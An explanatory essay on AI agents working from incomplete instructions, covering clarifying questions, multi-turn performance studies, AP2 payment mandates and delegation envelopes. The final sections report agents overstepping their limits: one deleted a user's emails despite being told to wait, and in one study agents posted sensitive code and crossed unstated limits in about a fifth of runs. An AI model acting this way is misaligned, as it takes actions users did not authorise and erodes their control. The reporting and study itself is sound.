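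Both agents could talk to the user, so the improvement came from keeping track of the user's answers rather than from asking questions. The users were characters played by a language model, such as Zoe, a marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake. The researchers had written down each character's preferences before the conversation began, so in a sense a specification already existed and the agent had to recover it by asking. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can discover goals that nobody gave it, but not whether it can help someone who hasn't formed any.

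### When asking doesn't help

An overconfident agent may not ask when it should, like the two agents that assumed they shared a time zone. If it is 99% sure the user wants central seats, it will value a question at 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. If people who place such orders actually want central seats only 60% of the time, the question is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32.

The user may not know the answer either. Suppose the newcomer to the concert hall says "side" or "centre" but has only an 80% chance of naming the seats she will like. An agent that follows her answer can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, so asking is worth 16 instead of 32. If she is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the agent could do as well by guessing. The agent would do better to send her the two photographs, which might help her decide.

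She may also be absent when the agent needs to ask. If she has left out a detail, she then loses the whole value of the answer instead of the effort of replying. With a 30% chance that the agent will have to choose between side and centre, she loses an average of 0.3 × 32 = 9.6 by leaving out the line. Writing it takes effort worth 2, so it is now worth including even for a single concert. The agent can ask its questions before she leaves, but only about choices that one of them can foresee.

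A user who is present may get tired of questions. LookOut allowed for this by waiting a while for a reply, then apologising and disappearing. Treating every question as equally burdensome misses part of the problem, since the tenth is usually more annoying than the first. Her answers may get worse too. Once she starts clicking "yes" without reading, each further question is a greater burden and gives the agent less information. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated users who would stop answering at a point it couldn't predict, so it had an incentive to ask about the most important details early. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant got better results with fewer questions.

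A question can influence what the user wants, just as a short list of suggestions can. The value-of-information formula can't account for this, because it uses the same preferences to measure the result before and after the question. If the question has changed her preferences, the agent may appear to have served her well when it has only persuaded her to want something different.

In an ordinary assistance game, the person's goals never change, so the agent can't steer them. Letting them change removes that protection. Ma and colleagues define the reward in their game as the number of current goals the agent has met. An agent trained to maximise this reward could do well by suggesting easy extra goals, such as adding birthday candles to the cake order. GOOD relies on prompting and isn't trained on this reward, so its results don't show whether a trained agent would learn to do this.

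## Experiments with AI systems that ask

Asking questions helps only if an agent recognises when to ask and can use the answers well. Researchers have tested both abilities in language models. Their results favour giving a model full information before it starts work, though the model often gets that information by asking.

### A short description, ten questions or a complete document

*Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2026) compared a short request, a request followed by questions, and a complete specification. It used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain and that nobody can correct once they are running.

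The researchers had a language model read existing contracts and write two texts about each: a description of about 140 words, like one a client might send, and a requirements document of about 1,700 words that gave every rule with exact values. Another model then had to write the contract without seeing the original. The researchers scored the new contract by running the same transactions through both and counting how often it behaved like the original.

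A third model played the client. It could read the original contract and answered each question in at most two sentences of plain English. The questions came from either a fixed checklist of ten or an interviewing agent that asked about whatever it found unclear. The results for 92 contracts were as follows.

| What the model had to work from | Match with the original |
|---|---|
| Short description | 55.6% |
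| Short description and checklist answers | 76.0% |
| Short description and interview answers | 79.4% |
| Complete document | 91.0% |

The answers therefore closed 58% to 67% of the gap between the description and the document. The difference between the checklist and the interview could be due to chance.

In one case, the description listed what a contract could do but not who was allowed to do it. The model assumed that only an owner could pause the contract, and its version matched the original in 25% of transactions. In reply to the checklist's question about anything unusual, the client said that any account could use every operation and that the contract kept no record of tokens. With that one answer, the match rose to 100%.

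Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. When another model checked 100 of the short descriptions, it found that 76 contradicted the contract at least once. But the checklist raised the score by about 25 points even for the 24 descriptions without a contradiction, so it must also have filled in omissions.

Part of the remaining gap may not matter to a client. A transaction counted as a failure if the new contract expected its inputs in a different form from the original, even if it would have done the same thing with them. The checklist didn't cover such details. If no other software uses the contract yet, the client might accept any sensible form, so the detail is underconstrained. If other software already calls the contract, the exact form matters a great deal.

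Whoever wrote the complete document could also read the finished contract, which doesn't yet exist when someone commissions a new one. The 91.0% therefore measures how well a model does with a nearly perfect specification, not how well people would do at writing one.

Reviewing and repairing the code afterwards did little to make up for missing information, adding at most about one point. An automated security check made the results worse. When the model had the complete document, its contracts matched the originals 95.3% of the time in this test, but only 82.5% of the time after the security check had rewritten most of them. Goel and colleagues had a model classify a sample of the changes, and it labelled 80% as breaking a stated requirement and 14% as fixing a real weakness that the requirements hadn't addressed. They recommend that a security checker present its findings to the client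 as questions. A client may well want to fix a weakness, but she may also have intended what the checker flagged, such as letting anybody pause the contract.

### Which questions to ask, and when to stop

Ten questions may be more than a client wants to answer, so Goel and colleagues also tried asking fewer. A single question about who may do what, about when an operation should fail, or about anything unusual raised the score by five or six points. Questions about fees and time limits added nothing on average. When the most useful questions came first, the first three produced about 62% of the improvement from all ten, and the first five produced about 74%. In the checklist's original order, the first three produced 37%.

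The researchers worked out the better order on half of the contracts and tested it on the other half, so it wasn't just fitted to the contracts used to find it. But it did no better than the original order on the 24 descriptions without a contradiction. The best questions probably depend on what clients tend to get wrong.

The models were bad at deciding when they had asked enough questions. One agent that could stop at any time asked 4.7 questions on average and scored 70.6%, 5.4 points lower than when it asked all ten. Another model, used only to decide whether the answers so far were sufficient, never ended the questioning early.

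The first agent didn't necessarily stop too soon. It asked about five fewer questions and scored about five points lower, so each extra question would have added roughly one point. Whether one point justifies another question depends on how much the client minds answering, which the study didn't measure. It probably does when the program will hold other people's money and nobody can fix it later, but it might not for a birthday invitation.

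The most efficient agent wrote its own follow-up questions. It asked 6.6 on average and scored 77.7%, about the same as the checklist with ten questions.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An agent that asks questions receives its instructions over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models handle this. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, arithmetic, summarising and similar tasks, and split each one into pieces. In one example, a piece contains the question of how long Jay will need to prepare for a snowball fight. Other pieces contain the facts that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

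Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it receives the information about melting will probably give three hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

A simulated user revealed at most one piece of an instruction per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Rewording the instructions explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original score when the same pieces arrived as a list in a single message.

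The models mainly became less consistent. Their best attempts at a task were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and then relied on it even when it was wrong. They also lost track of what the user had said in the middle of the conversation.

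This is evidence against giving these models instructions piece by piece, but it doesn't show that asking questions does harm. Nobody had told the models that more information was coming, and the user wouldn't give several pieces at once even if a model asked for them. The models typically went wrong by answering when they should have asked or waited.

Repeating all the instructions at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the instructions came in pieces, 76.6 when a final message restated them all, and 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The earlier messages were still lowering its score after the restatement. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the researchers suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, the user should ask the model to summarise all the requests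 and start a new conversation from the summary. The user would still work out what to say through conversation, but the model would do the task from a single written specification.

### Where the effect stands in 2026

Newer models have improved mainly at coding. According to The Decoder, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

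Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models on them in September 2026. Average accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% with several. The average includes two small, older models, but recent ones also did much worse with several messages on non-coding tasks.

| | Code, one message | Code, several | Databases, one message | Databases, several |
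|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 94% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 93% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 42% |

The database scores need some caution because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% when the instructions came in pieces, a surprisingly narrow range for models of such different ability. The way the researchers split up or scored these tasks may have made many of them impossible to get right.

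Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user discusses a requirement without changing it. In one example, a customer wants to buy four bags. She either spends two extra messages clarifying that part of the order or suggests buying two bags and then decides against it. She still wants four bags in both versions, but average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 51.0% with the clarification and to 47.4% with the rejected suggestion. Many of the new errors included the rejected suggestion.

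The effect of the clarifying messages varied widely. In coding tasks, they reduced Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 88% to 58%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 93% to 92%. For some models, then, asking a question takes the user's time and also makes errors more likely, because it lengthens the conversation. This matters most for people who are still making up their minds, since they suggest things and then drop them.

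Written specifications can have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues put the original task, the suggestion and its rejection into a single message, accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 91.7% for the task alone. An agent may do better with a statement of only what the user now wants than with one that also records the ideas she rejected.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models do worse because of their own earlier replies. They took 2,973 conversations in which the instructions had come in pieces, replaced all but the last of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so earlier replies explain at most a small part of the drop in performance. Earlier replies matter more in some conversations than in others. Among 237 that had gone badly,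 replacing one reply improved the result in 64%. Some of these would have improved on a second try anyway, but a check with one model suggested that replacing the reply helped more than a second try alone.

Putting everything in one message doesn't help with every kind of task. *DailySafe* (2026) tests whether models notice dangers in everyday situations. Merging the user's messages and pictures into one request lowered one of its two scores for 9 of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol, which dropped from 92.5% to 89.7%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) covers factual questions. Models that couldn't look anything up lost 4.0 points when a question came in pieces, of which 2.5 came from rewording the question and 1.5 from spreading it over several messages.

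Training can also reduce the problem. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory instead of rereading the whole conversation. The training used only arithmetic problems, but the models also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to imitate the answers they give when they have the whole instruction, and concludes that this can largely close the gap. It tested five models, with only about 100 instructions per task.

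*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a second model rewrites the user's scattered remarks as one explicit instruction, and argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem. However, several recent models have nearly solved it for coding without a second model. The drop therefore seems to come from how developers have trained these models rather than from a flaw in conversation as a way to give instructions.

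### Training a model to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about pictures. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between 1 and 15 details from each. The remaining details became a short request, which might mention a cat on a sofa but not the cat's colour or the window behind it. The model could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. The simulated user had the full description but answered only what the model asked.

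The model then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that another model found in that description. The model tried each request 32 times, and training made it more likely to ask the kinds of questions that had led to above-average rewards for that request.

On 78 new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. Without asking any questions, the two models recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had not made the model better at guessing. A model can therefore guess about one detail in seven from the rest of the request, and has to ask for most of the others.

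The trained model also asked too few questions when it could choose how many to ask, and it recovered less than when it had to ask one for each hidden detail. The untrained model rarely asked any when it had the choice.

In a preregistered study, 76 people used both models, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The trained model in this study had learned from simulated users who answered every question. Training with users who might stop at any point had brought no clear benefit, even when the model was tested with other users who might stop.

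| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer to the photograph a picture was when made after the questions rather than from the participant's first prompt, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model achieved nearly twice the gain with fewer but longer questions. Both gains are small, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher similarity score doesn't mean people liked the picture more.

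Like the directors in Clark and Krych's Lego experiment, the participants left out details even though they could see the goal throughout. The questions then revealed the missing details.

The study shows that good questions are better than bad ones, but because both models asked questions, it doesn't show that questions are better than a form. A form with fields for the background, lighting and camera angle might have prompted people to mention the same details.

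### Gaps that an agent doesn't notice

A simulated user with a hidden list of details ensures that the agent has something to ask about. In ordinary work, the agent first has to notice that something is missing, and most tests of coding agents don't require this. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined the 26 software benchmarks that AI companies used in 39 major model releases, and found that in 24 of them the agent could take the specification as correct and complete. If developers optimise for such benchmarks, they do little to teach agents to question the specifications they receive.

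*SLR-Eval* tests whether agents can find what is wrong with a specification. It uses 58 proposals for changes to large open-source projects such as Linux and Python. In these projects, experienced developers discuss a major change in public before anybody builds it, with an average of 94 comments from 15 reviewers. The researchers turned the problems reviewers found and the changes they agreed on into 1,726 criteria. The agents received the original proposal, the existing code and earlier discussions, but not the reviewers' comments.

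One proposal was for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many computers. Some programs have parts that are useful only if they all run at once, so the proposal was to let users group these parts and start them together. An application could have several groups, but the proposal didn't specify whether one group could start if there was no room for another, and a reviewer had to ask.

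Omissions like this made up 58% of the problems that reviewers found. Agents found them least often, at 22.8% on average across 23 combinations of model and settings, and were better at spotting ambiguities and contradictions. They did worst, at 11.1%, on questions about a proposal's scope, rationale and main design decisions. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1 overall.

These figures probably understate what the agents noticed, because an agent got no credit for a genuine problem that the reviewers hadn't mentioned. Some of the reviewers' decisions may also have been matters of preference, which analysis would not reveal. The agents had nobody to ask, and even when they found a problem, they met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it. In a real project, they could have raised the problem and let the developers choose the solution.

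Even so, an agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. Calculating each question's value doesn't help, because the agent can rank only the questions it has thought of. A fixed checklist can help, as it did for the smart contracts, because someone who knows the field has already worked out what people tend to leave out.

If an agent misses a gap in its instructions, the user may have to correct it afterwards, and models differ in how they respond. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with solvable and unsolvable mathematics questions. Some models almost completely resisted corrections, even appropriate ones, while others gave in so easily that a user could talk them into a wrong answer. Users therefore can't rely on correction equally with every model.

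### Clients who know every answer

Most of these experiments have the same basic design. The researchers start with a complete specification, hide or split up part of it, and measure how well the model does with what is left. They know the right answer, so they can score thousands of conversations automatically. Tests of software agents often work this way too. *SLR-Eval* describes two of them, Ambig-SWE and ClarifyCodeBench, which remove details from coding tasks and test whether the agent asks a simulated user for them.

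This design produces only underexpressed details, because the researchers remove them from a finished specification. An indeterminate detail would have no answer to remove. Like those of Ma and colleagues' shopping experiment, the results therefore don't show how well a model can help somebody decide.

The people in the picture study were in the same position as the simulated users. They were trying to recreate a photograph, so the right colour for the cat was its colour in the photograph. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that people who delegate real work may have uncertain or changing preferences, and say these cases need further experiments.

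The customer who considers two bags and returns to four is more like someone making up her mind. But Chen and colleagues had written her decision in advance, and nothing the model said could affect it. The experiment tests whether a model can keep up with a user's decisions, not whether its questions lead her to good or bad ones.

The design also handles details poorly when the user has no preference about them. In the picture experiments, every hidden detail counted as something the user wanted, so the model was rewarded as much for asking about the pattern on a cushion as for asking what the picture was of. When the researchers gave more weight to details that seemed important, the results barely changed. But no weighting can represent a user who would be equally happy with stripes or spots. A model trained this way may learn to ask people about things they don't care about.

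Simulated users probably make asking look better than it is. The simulated client in the smart-contract study knew the whole contract and never got tired or contradicted itself. Goel and colleagues call their results optimistic because real clients may be unsure or inconsistent. They also note that a real client might volunteer more than the simulated one did, which would help.

It is less clear whether Laban and Hayashi's simulated user made the task too easy or too hard. They think performance drops more with real users, because the simulated user always supplied everything the model needed by the end and rarely did anything unexpected. But few people reveal a request one fact at a time, so the simulation may also have made the task harder than it usually is. Splitting the instructions into fewer pieces didn't help much, though. In a smaller test, both models became unreliable even when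 the instructions came in two messages.

Goel and colleagues want to run a follow-up study in which people who commission contracts write down their requirements before any contract exists. This would measure what clients can express without a finished program to describe. To learn about indeterminate details, researchers would also need to observe people as they make up their minds. For example, they could ask people to commission a poster for their own living room and randomly assign them to fill in a form, answer a series of questions or react to a few drafts. The best measure of success would be whether the poster was still on the wall a year later.

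### Talking until the goal is fully specified

*ADEPTS* describes five levels of dealing with ambiguity. At the fourth, the agent talks with the user until the goal is "fully specified". At the fifth, it can also ask for more information while it works. In the framework's example, the user has said which airline she wants to fly with, but the agent finds that the airline's website is down, so it asks which other airline she would accept. *ADEPTS* therefore does not rely on one conversation at the start to settle everything.

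An agent can reach the fourth level if "fully specified" means only that it has filled in a booking form. The experiments give less reason to think it can do so if the phrase means that every choice the agent could face has been settled. Conditions in the smart-contract study were close to ideal, since the client knew every answer and nothing changed during the work. The model still did worse with the checklist or the interview than with the complete document, and even with that document its contracts behaved differently from the originals in 9% of transactions.

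An agent that asks questions until the goal is fully specified also has to recognise when it is. The models were bad at this even though a full specification existed. Goel and colleagues could tell how much an agent had missed by comparing against the original contract. In ordinary use, neither the user nor the agent has anything similar.

More realistically, the agent can stop when no other question seems worth asking, which doesn't require it to know whether the goal is fully specified. But it can weigh only the questions it thinks of. An agent booking a flight may ask about the airline, the time and the ticket class, but never find out that the passenger is bringing a dog.

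## Mandates signed before an agent acts

A human travel agent might never learn about the dog either. People gave mandates to other people long before they gave them to AI agents, and lawyers and armies both have views on what to do when the instructions don't cover a situation.

### Instructions between people

In law, *agency* is the relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person consents. The American Law Institute defines it roughly this way in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to people who use AI agents. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool, so its rules can serve as a model for AI agents but are not binding on them.

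Under the Restatement, a human agent's authority covers what the principal's words state or imply, and whatever is necessary to achieve her objectives. It depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding how to act, which may be long after the principal signed anything. Suppose an assistant with standing instructions to order printer paper learns that the office has flooded. He can't reasonably believe his employer still wants paper delivered there, even though the instructions haven't changed.

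The test also protects an agent who makes a reasonable mistake. If "close to the stage" could fairly mean the side seats, an assistant who buys them has acted within his authority, even if his employer wanted the centre. But if he notices that the instruction is unclear and can reach her, under the Restatement he should ask her for direction.

Soldiers often can't rely on reaching the person who gave an order. American military doctrine therefore has commanders include in their orders a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result they want, known as the *commander's intent*. For example, a captain may have orders to seize a bridge so that a supply column can cross the river. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the captain can no longer carry out the task as given, but if he knows its purpose, he can look for a ford.

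The captain also briefs the order back. He first tells the commander in his own words what he thinks the order requires, and later explains how he plans to carry it out. The plan usually reveals more than the restatement, because it includes choices the order left open. An agent briefing back the ticket order might say that it will try the resale site if the box office sells out, and the user could then object.

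### Buying tickets under version 0.1

The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, includes a simple brief-back. Version 0.1 of AP2 takes the ticket order through these steps:

1. The user asks for two tickets to a July show in Las Vegas, for at most $1,000 and as close to the main stage as possible.
2. The agent repeats what it thinks she wants it to buy, and she confirms this, for example with a fingerprint.
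3. She signs an *Intent Mandate*, which contains the agent's description of her request in ordinary language and an expiry time. She can then leave.
4. The merchant receives the mandate, finds three kinds of seating that fit, and can't tell which she wants. It asks to show her the options.
5. The agent calls her back. She picks one and signs a *Cart Mandate* for those exact seats at that exact price.

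This is closer to a conversation than the word "mandate" suggests. Before the user leaves, the agent repeats her request, which gives her some evidence of what it has understood. Calling her back lets her choose between real seats, which helps even if she had no preference when she signed.

But AP2 lets the merchant choose whether to call her back or sell her the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. The merchant may weigh the sales it would lose by interrupting buyers against the returns and complaints it would get by guessing. It may therefore be less likely to ask her if a mistake would cost it little, as when it never gives refunds.

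The example also treats "as close to the main stage as possible" as a condition that several kinds of seating can meet. The phrase literally ranks the seats, so only the closest pair under $1,000 would satisfy it. The cheapest pair that a merchant considers close enough will probably be further away.

AP2 also provides a sample Intent Mandate for buying shoes. In plain words, its fields are as follows.

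| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of the request | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" |
| Merchants | None named |
| Product codes | None named |
| Must be refundable | Yes |
| Expires | 16 September 2025, 15:00 UTC |
| User must confirm the cart | No |

The last field matters most. Setting it to "no" lets the agent buy without further approval once the purchase meets all the conditions, according to Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the documentation for a software package that implements the protocol.

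The sample has no price limit, so an $800 pair of red shoes from any shop that gives refunds would satisfy it. The user knows her size but hasn't stated it, though an agent could perhaps find it in her past orders. "Cool" is harder to specify, because she may not know which shoes she finds cool until she sees them. The refund condition helps, since she can return a pair she dislikes. The sample is meant to show programmers the format and isn't a recommendation, but it shows that a correctly formatted mandate may leave much of what the user wants unspecified.

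### Constraints that a program can check

Version 0.2, which Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates to April 2026, replaces the Intent Mandate with *open mandates*. An open mandate contains constraints that a purchase must meet, but it isn't yet tied to a particular purchase. The user reads and approves it on a screen that no language model controls.

Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs two *closed mandates* for that exact purchase. One goes to the merchant and covers the items, and the other goes to the companies that handle the payment. Under AP2, each recipient must use ordinary, predictable code to check that the closed mandate meets every constraint in the open one. If a $1,400 purchase exceeds the open mandate's spending limit, it will fail this check regardless of the agent's reasons for making it.

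AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints on the amount, payee, payment method and date, among other things. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. These constraints can express some parts of the ticket order better than others.

| Part of the order | What the constraints can express |
|---|---|
| Two tickets | A quantity |
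| At most $1,000 | A limit on the final payment |
| When they go on sale | A range of dates for the payment |
| As close to the main stage as possible | Only a list of acceptable product codes |

The order left open whether the $1,000 limit includes fees, and applying the limit to the final payment means that it does. A pair of tickets that costs $960 plus $90 in fees comes to $1,050, so the check rejects it. A user who meant $1,000 before fees will miss tickets she would have bought.

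The list of codes works less well for the seats. If the merchant gives every adjacent pair a code before the sale, the user can approve 40 good pairs in advance. But the list doesn't rank them, so the agent passes the check even if it buys the worst pair while the best is still available. Developers can add a new type of constraint, such as a maximum distance from the stage, but they have to think of it first and supply the fields and a procedure for checking them.

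Even a number can be ambiguous. The protocol describes the payment limit as a whole number of cents, and in one of its examples $200 appears as 20000. But another example has a maximum of 100.50. A program following the description would have to reject that value or read it as about a dollar.

The protocol's checks begin only after the request has been turned into constraints. In version 0.2, the agent works out what the user wants and then assembles the mandate, and AP2 leaves how it does this "outside of the scope of this specification". So a language model may decide which 40 pairs count as close to the stage, and every later check will rely on that decision. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, the checks can close the evaluation gap but not the requirement gap.

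It is reasonable to leave this step open, because a payment protocol doesn't need to dictate whether an agent uses a form, a conversation or photographs of the view. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still requires the agent to repeat its understanding to the user, and a merchant that is unsure can call her back. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant does this by returning an "unresolved_constraint" error.

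However, none of the published fields in the new mandates holds the agent's description of the request in ordinary language. Under version 0.1, the merchant received this description as a sentence, which no simple program could check. Version 0.2 instead gives the merchant terms that a program can check, but they may leave out much of what the user asked for.

### What a signature shows

A valid signature shows that somebody using the user's key approved a particular text, and that nobody has changed the text since. If the later checks succeed, they show that the purchase meets the text's constraints. They don't show that the user read the text carefully, that it matches what she wants, or that it covers what happened afterwards, so an agent could buy her two seats behind a pillar and every signature would still be valid.

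AP2 accurately describes the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. But the promise of "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" in its statement of principles is too strong, because the signature proves only the user's approval.

The guide to disputes in version 0.1 illustrates the difference. Suppose a user asks for red shoes, but the agent picks blue ones and she approves the cart without noticing. The merchant can produce the cart she signed, which proves that she approved blue shoes but not that she wanted them. If the agent buys shoes without showing her the cart, comparing the purchase with the mandate will reveal the mistake if they are blue, but not if they are red and she thinks they are hideous.

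Merchants may use signed mandates as evidence against a customer who disputes a payment. Somebody who has signed for "cool red shoes" will find it hard to argue that she never agreed to the pair her agent bought. AP2 lets each payment network decide who bears the loss.

Version 0.2 appears to be the latest, and the documentation still described it in August 2026. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, whose working groups will continue the standard. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* points out that 0.2 is a pre-release number, so the details may well change.

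The card industry is also working on records of intent. In autumn 2026, EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, asked for feedback on a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework proposes services that would let the companies involved register and retrieve what a consumer authorised before, during and after a payment. Better access to the record would make breaches easier to prove, but it wouldn't add anything the consumer had left out. Many consumers seem to want to keep the final decision. PYMNTS reports that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

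### Delegation envelopes

Mandates for office work involve conditions that are harder to check than a price, such as whether a document is current or whether an employee may approve her own request. For such work, *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, April 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking.

In their main example, someone tells an agent, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." Before acting, the agent has to turn this into four contracts.

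| Contract | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What the task is | Arrive before the meeting starts, in the same cabin class |
| Evidentiary | What information the agent may rely on | The current travel policy, and fares less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural | How the agent may work | Check the policy, search for flights, hold a fare and release it if nobody approves |
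| Institutional | What the agent has authority to do | Act alone only on domestic trips that cost at most $200 more |

Their sample mandate actually gives the cap as 200 with no currency, though they presumably mean dollars.

An action is inside the envelope if it satisfies all four contracts. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks for approval at the boundary, and outside it either passes the decision to someone with more authority or does nothing. If a suitable domestic flight costs $150 more, for example, the agent can hold the fare and draft a message about the change, but it needs approval to buy the ticket. For an international trip, it has to refer any change to a person, whatever the price.

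Holding a fare is useful because the agent can undo it. The contracts also reveal some missing details before the agent acts, but only details that have a field in the contract. Under the sample mandate, for example, the agent must ask for the new meeting time if nobody has supplied it.

The boundary is not fully clear. Armesto and Kolb want the agent to ask when a fare is close to the cap, but they don't specify how close. Their sample mandate permits everything up to 200 and escalates everything above it, which leaves no range in which to ask.

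A second version of the envelope allows for doubt. The agent may take an action *a* only if

Pr(*a* satisfies all four contracts) ≥ α(R(*a*)).

R(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and α is the required probability, which never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose a company requires 80% for holding a fare and 98% for buying a ticket. If an agent is 95% sure about each of the four contracts and its doubts are independent, it will be about 81% sure of all four, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. It may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

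This differs from calculating the value of a question, because the threshold depends on the action and not on the drawbacks of asking. If the last seat is about to sell, that calculation might favour buying it at once, but the envelope still requires approval. A company may prefer a fixed threshold because it is easier to inspect than an agent's estimate of the harm from a delay. But the agent still has to estimate the probability, so an overconfident agent will think it is inside the envelope when it isn't.

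Permitting each step separately isn't always enough, because steps that are allowed individually can be forbidden together. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an employee may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment, because a second person has to review it. A rule that covers one step at a time can't enforce this. Costs can also add up. An agent that rebooks ten trips for $190 more each has spent an extra $1,900 without once exceeding the cap. The envelope therefore needs rules about whole sequences of steps, such as limits on their order and total risk. AP2 has a simple rule of this kind, a budget that counts everything the agent has already spent under the same mandate.

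Armesto and Kolb, both executives at a company that develops agent systems, describe their paper as a conceptual framework and report no experiment. They suggest how to test the idea and predict that closing a large gap in a contract will help more than giving the model more reasoning time.

### Gaps in a mandate and breaches of it

As with the ticket order, an agent can fail because its mandate has a gap or because it breaches a limit the mandate sets. Better wording may not help prevent a breach.

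SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. It started deleting them anyway. Her instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. A longer instruction could have been lost just as easily, but denying the agent delete access would have stopped it.

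Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how often agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 real cases and turned them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and healthcare. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from her account.

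Four models attempted every task with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of these runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and software.

The one-in-five figure mostly reflects agents crossing unstated limits rather than disobeying orders. The researchers generally didn't mention the forbidden action in anything the agent could see, so the agent had to infer, for example, that consulting a forum doesn't include posting on it. In *AM-Bench*, where the full instruction stated every constraint, agents broke the constraints in only 1.3% of runs. The tasks were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that agents respect written limits much better than unwritten ones.

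The 19.2% also covers both gaps and breaches. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to overstep. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a vague scope or an ambiguous phrase, and these are mostly gaps. The other nine come from elsewhere, such as a shortcut around the approved procedure, or somebody without authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable. Overstepping in these cases looks more like a breach. The overall rate therefore doesn't show how many cases better mandates would have prevented.

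Some of the runs would also be judged differently under agency law. If an instruction has two plausible meanings and the agent acts on the unintended one, the study can count the agent as having exceeded its authority. Under the Restatement, a human agent who made the same choice might have acted within his authority if his reading was reasonable and he had no reason to notice the ambiguity.

People and models can disagree about whether an agent went beyond what the user allowed, even when they read the same run. In one task, the user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, along with a short memo. A human rater thought it had gone too far, while the model that judged the runs classified the extra details as harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

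Agents overstepped their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. Reasoning effort barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort. This fits Armesto and Kolb's view that longer thinking doesn't make up for missing authority, though the study didn't test whether their contracts would help.

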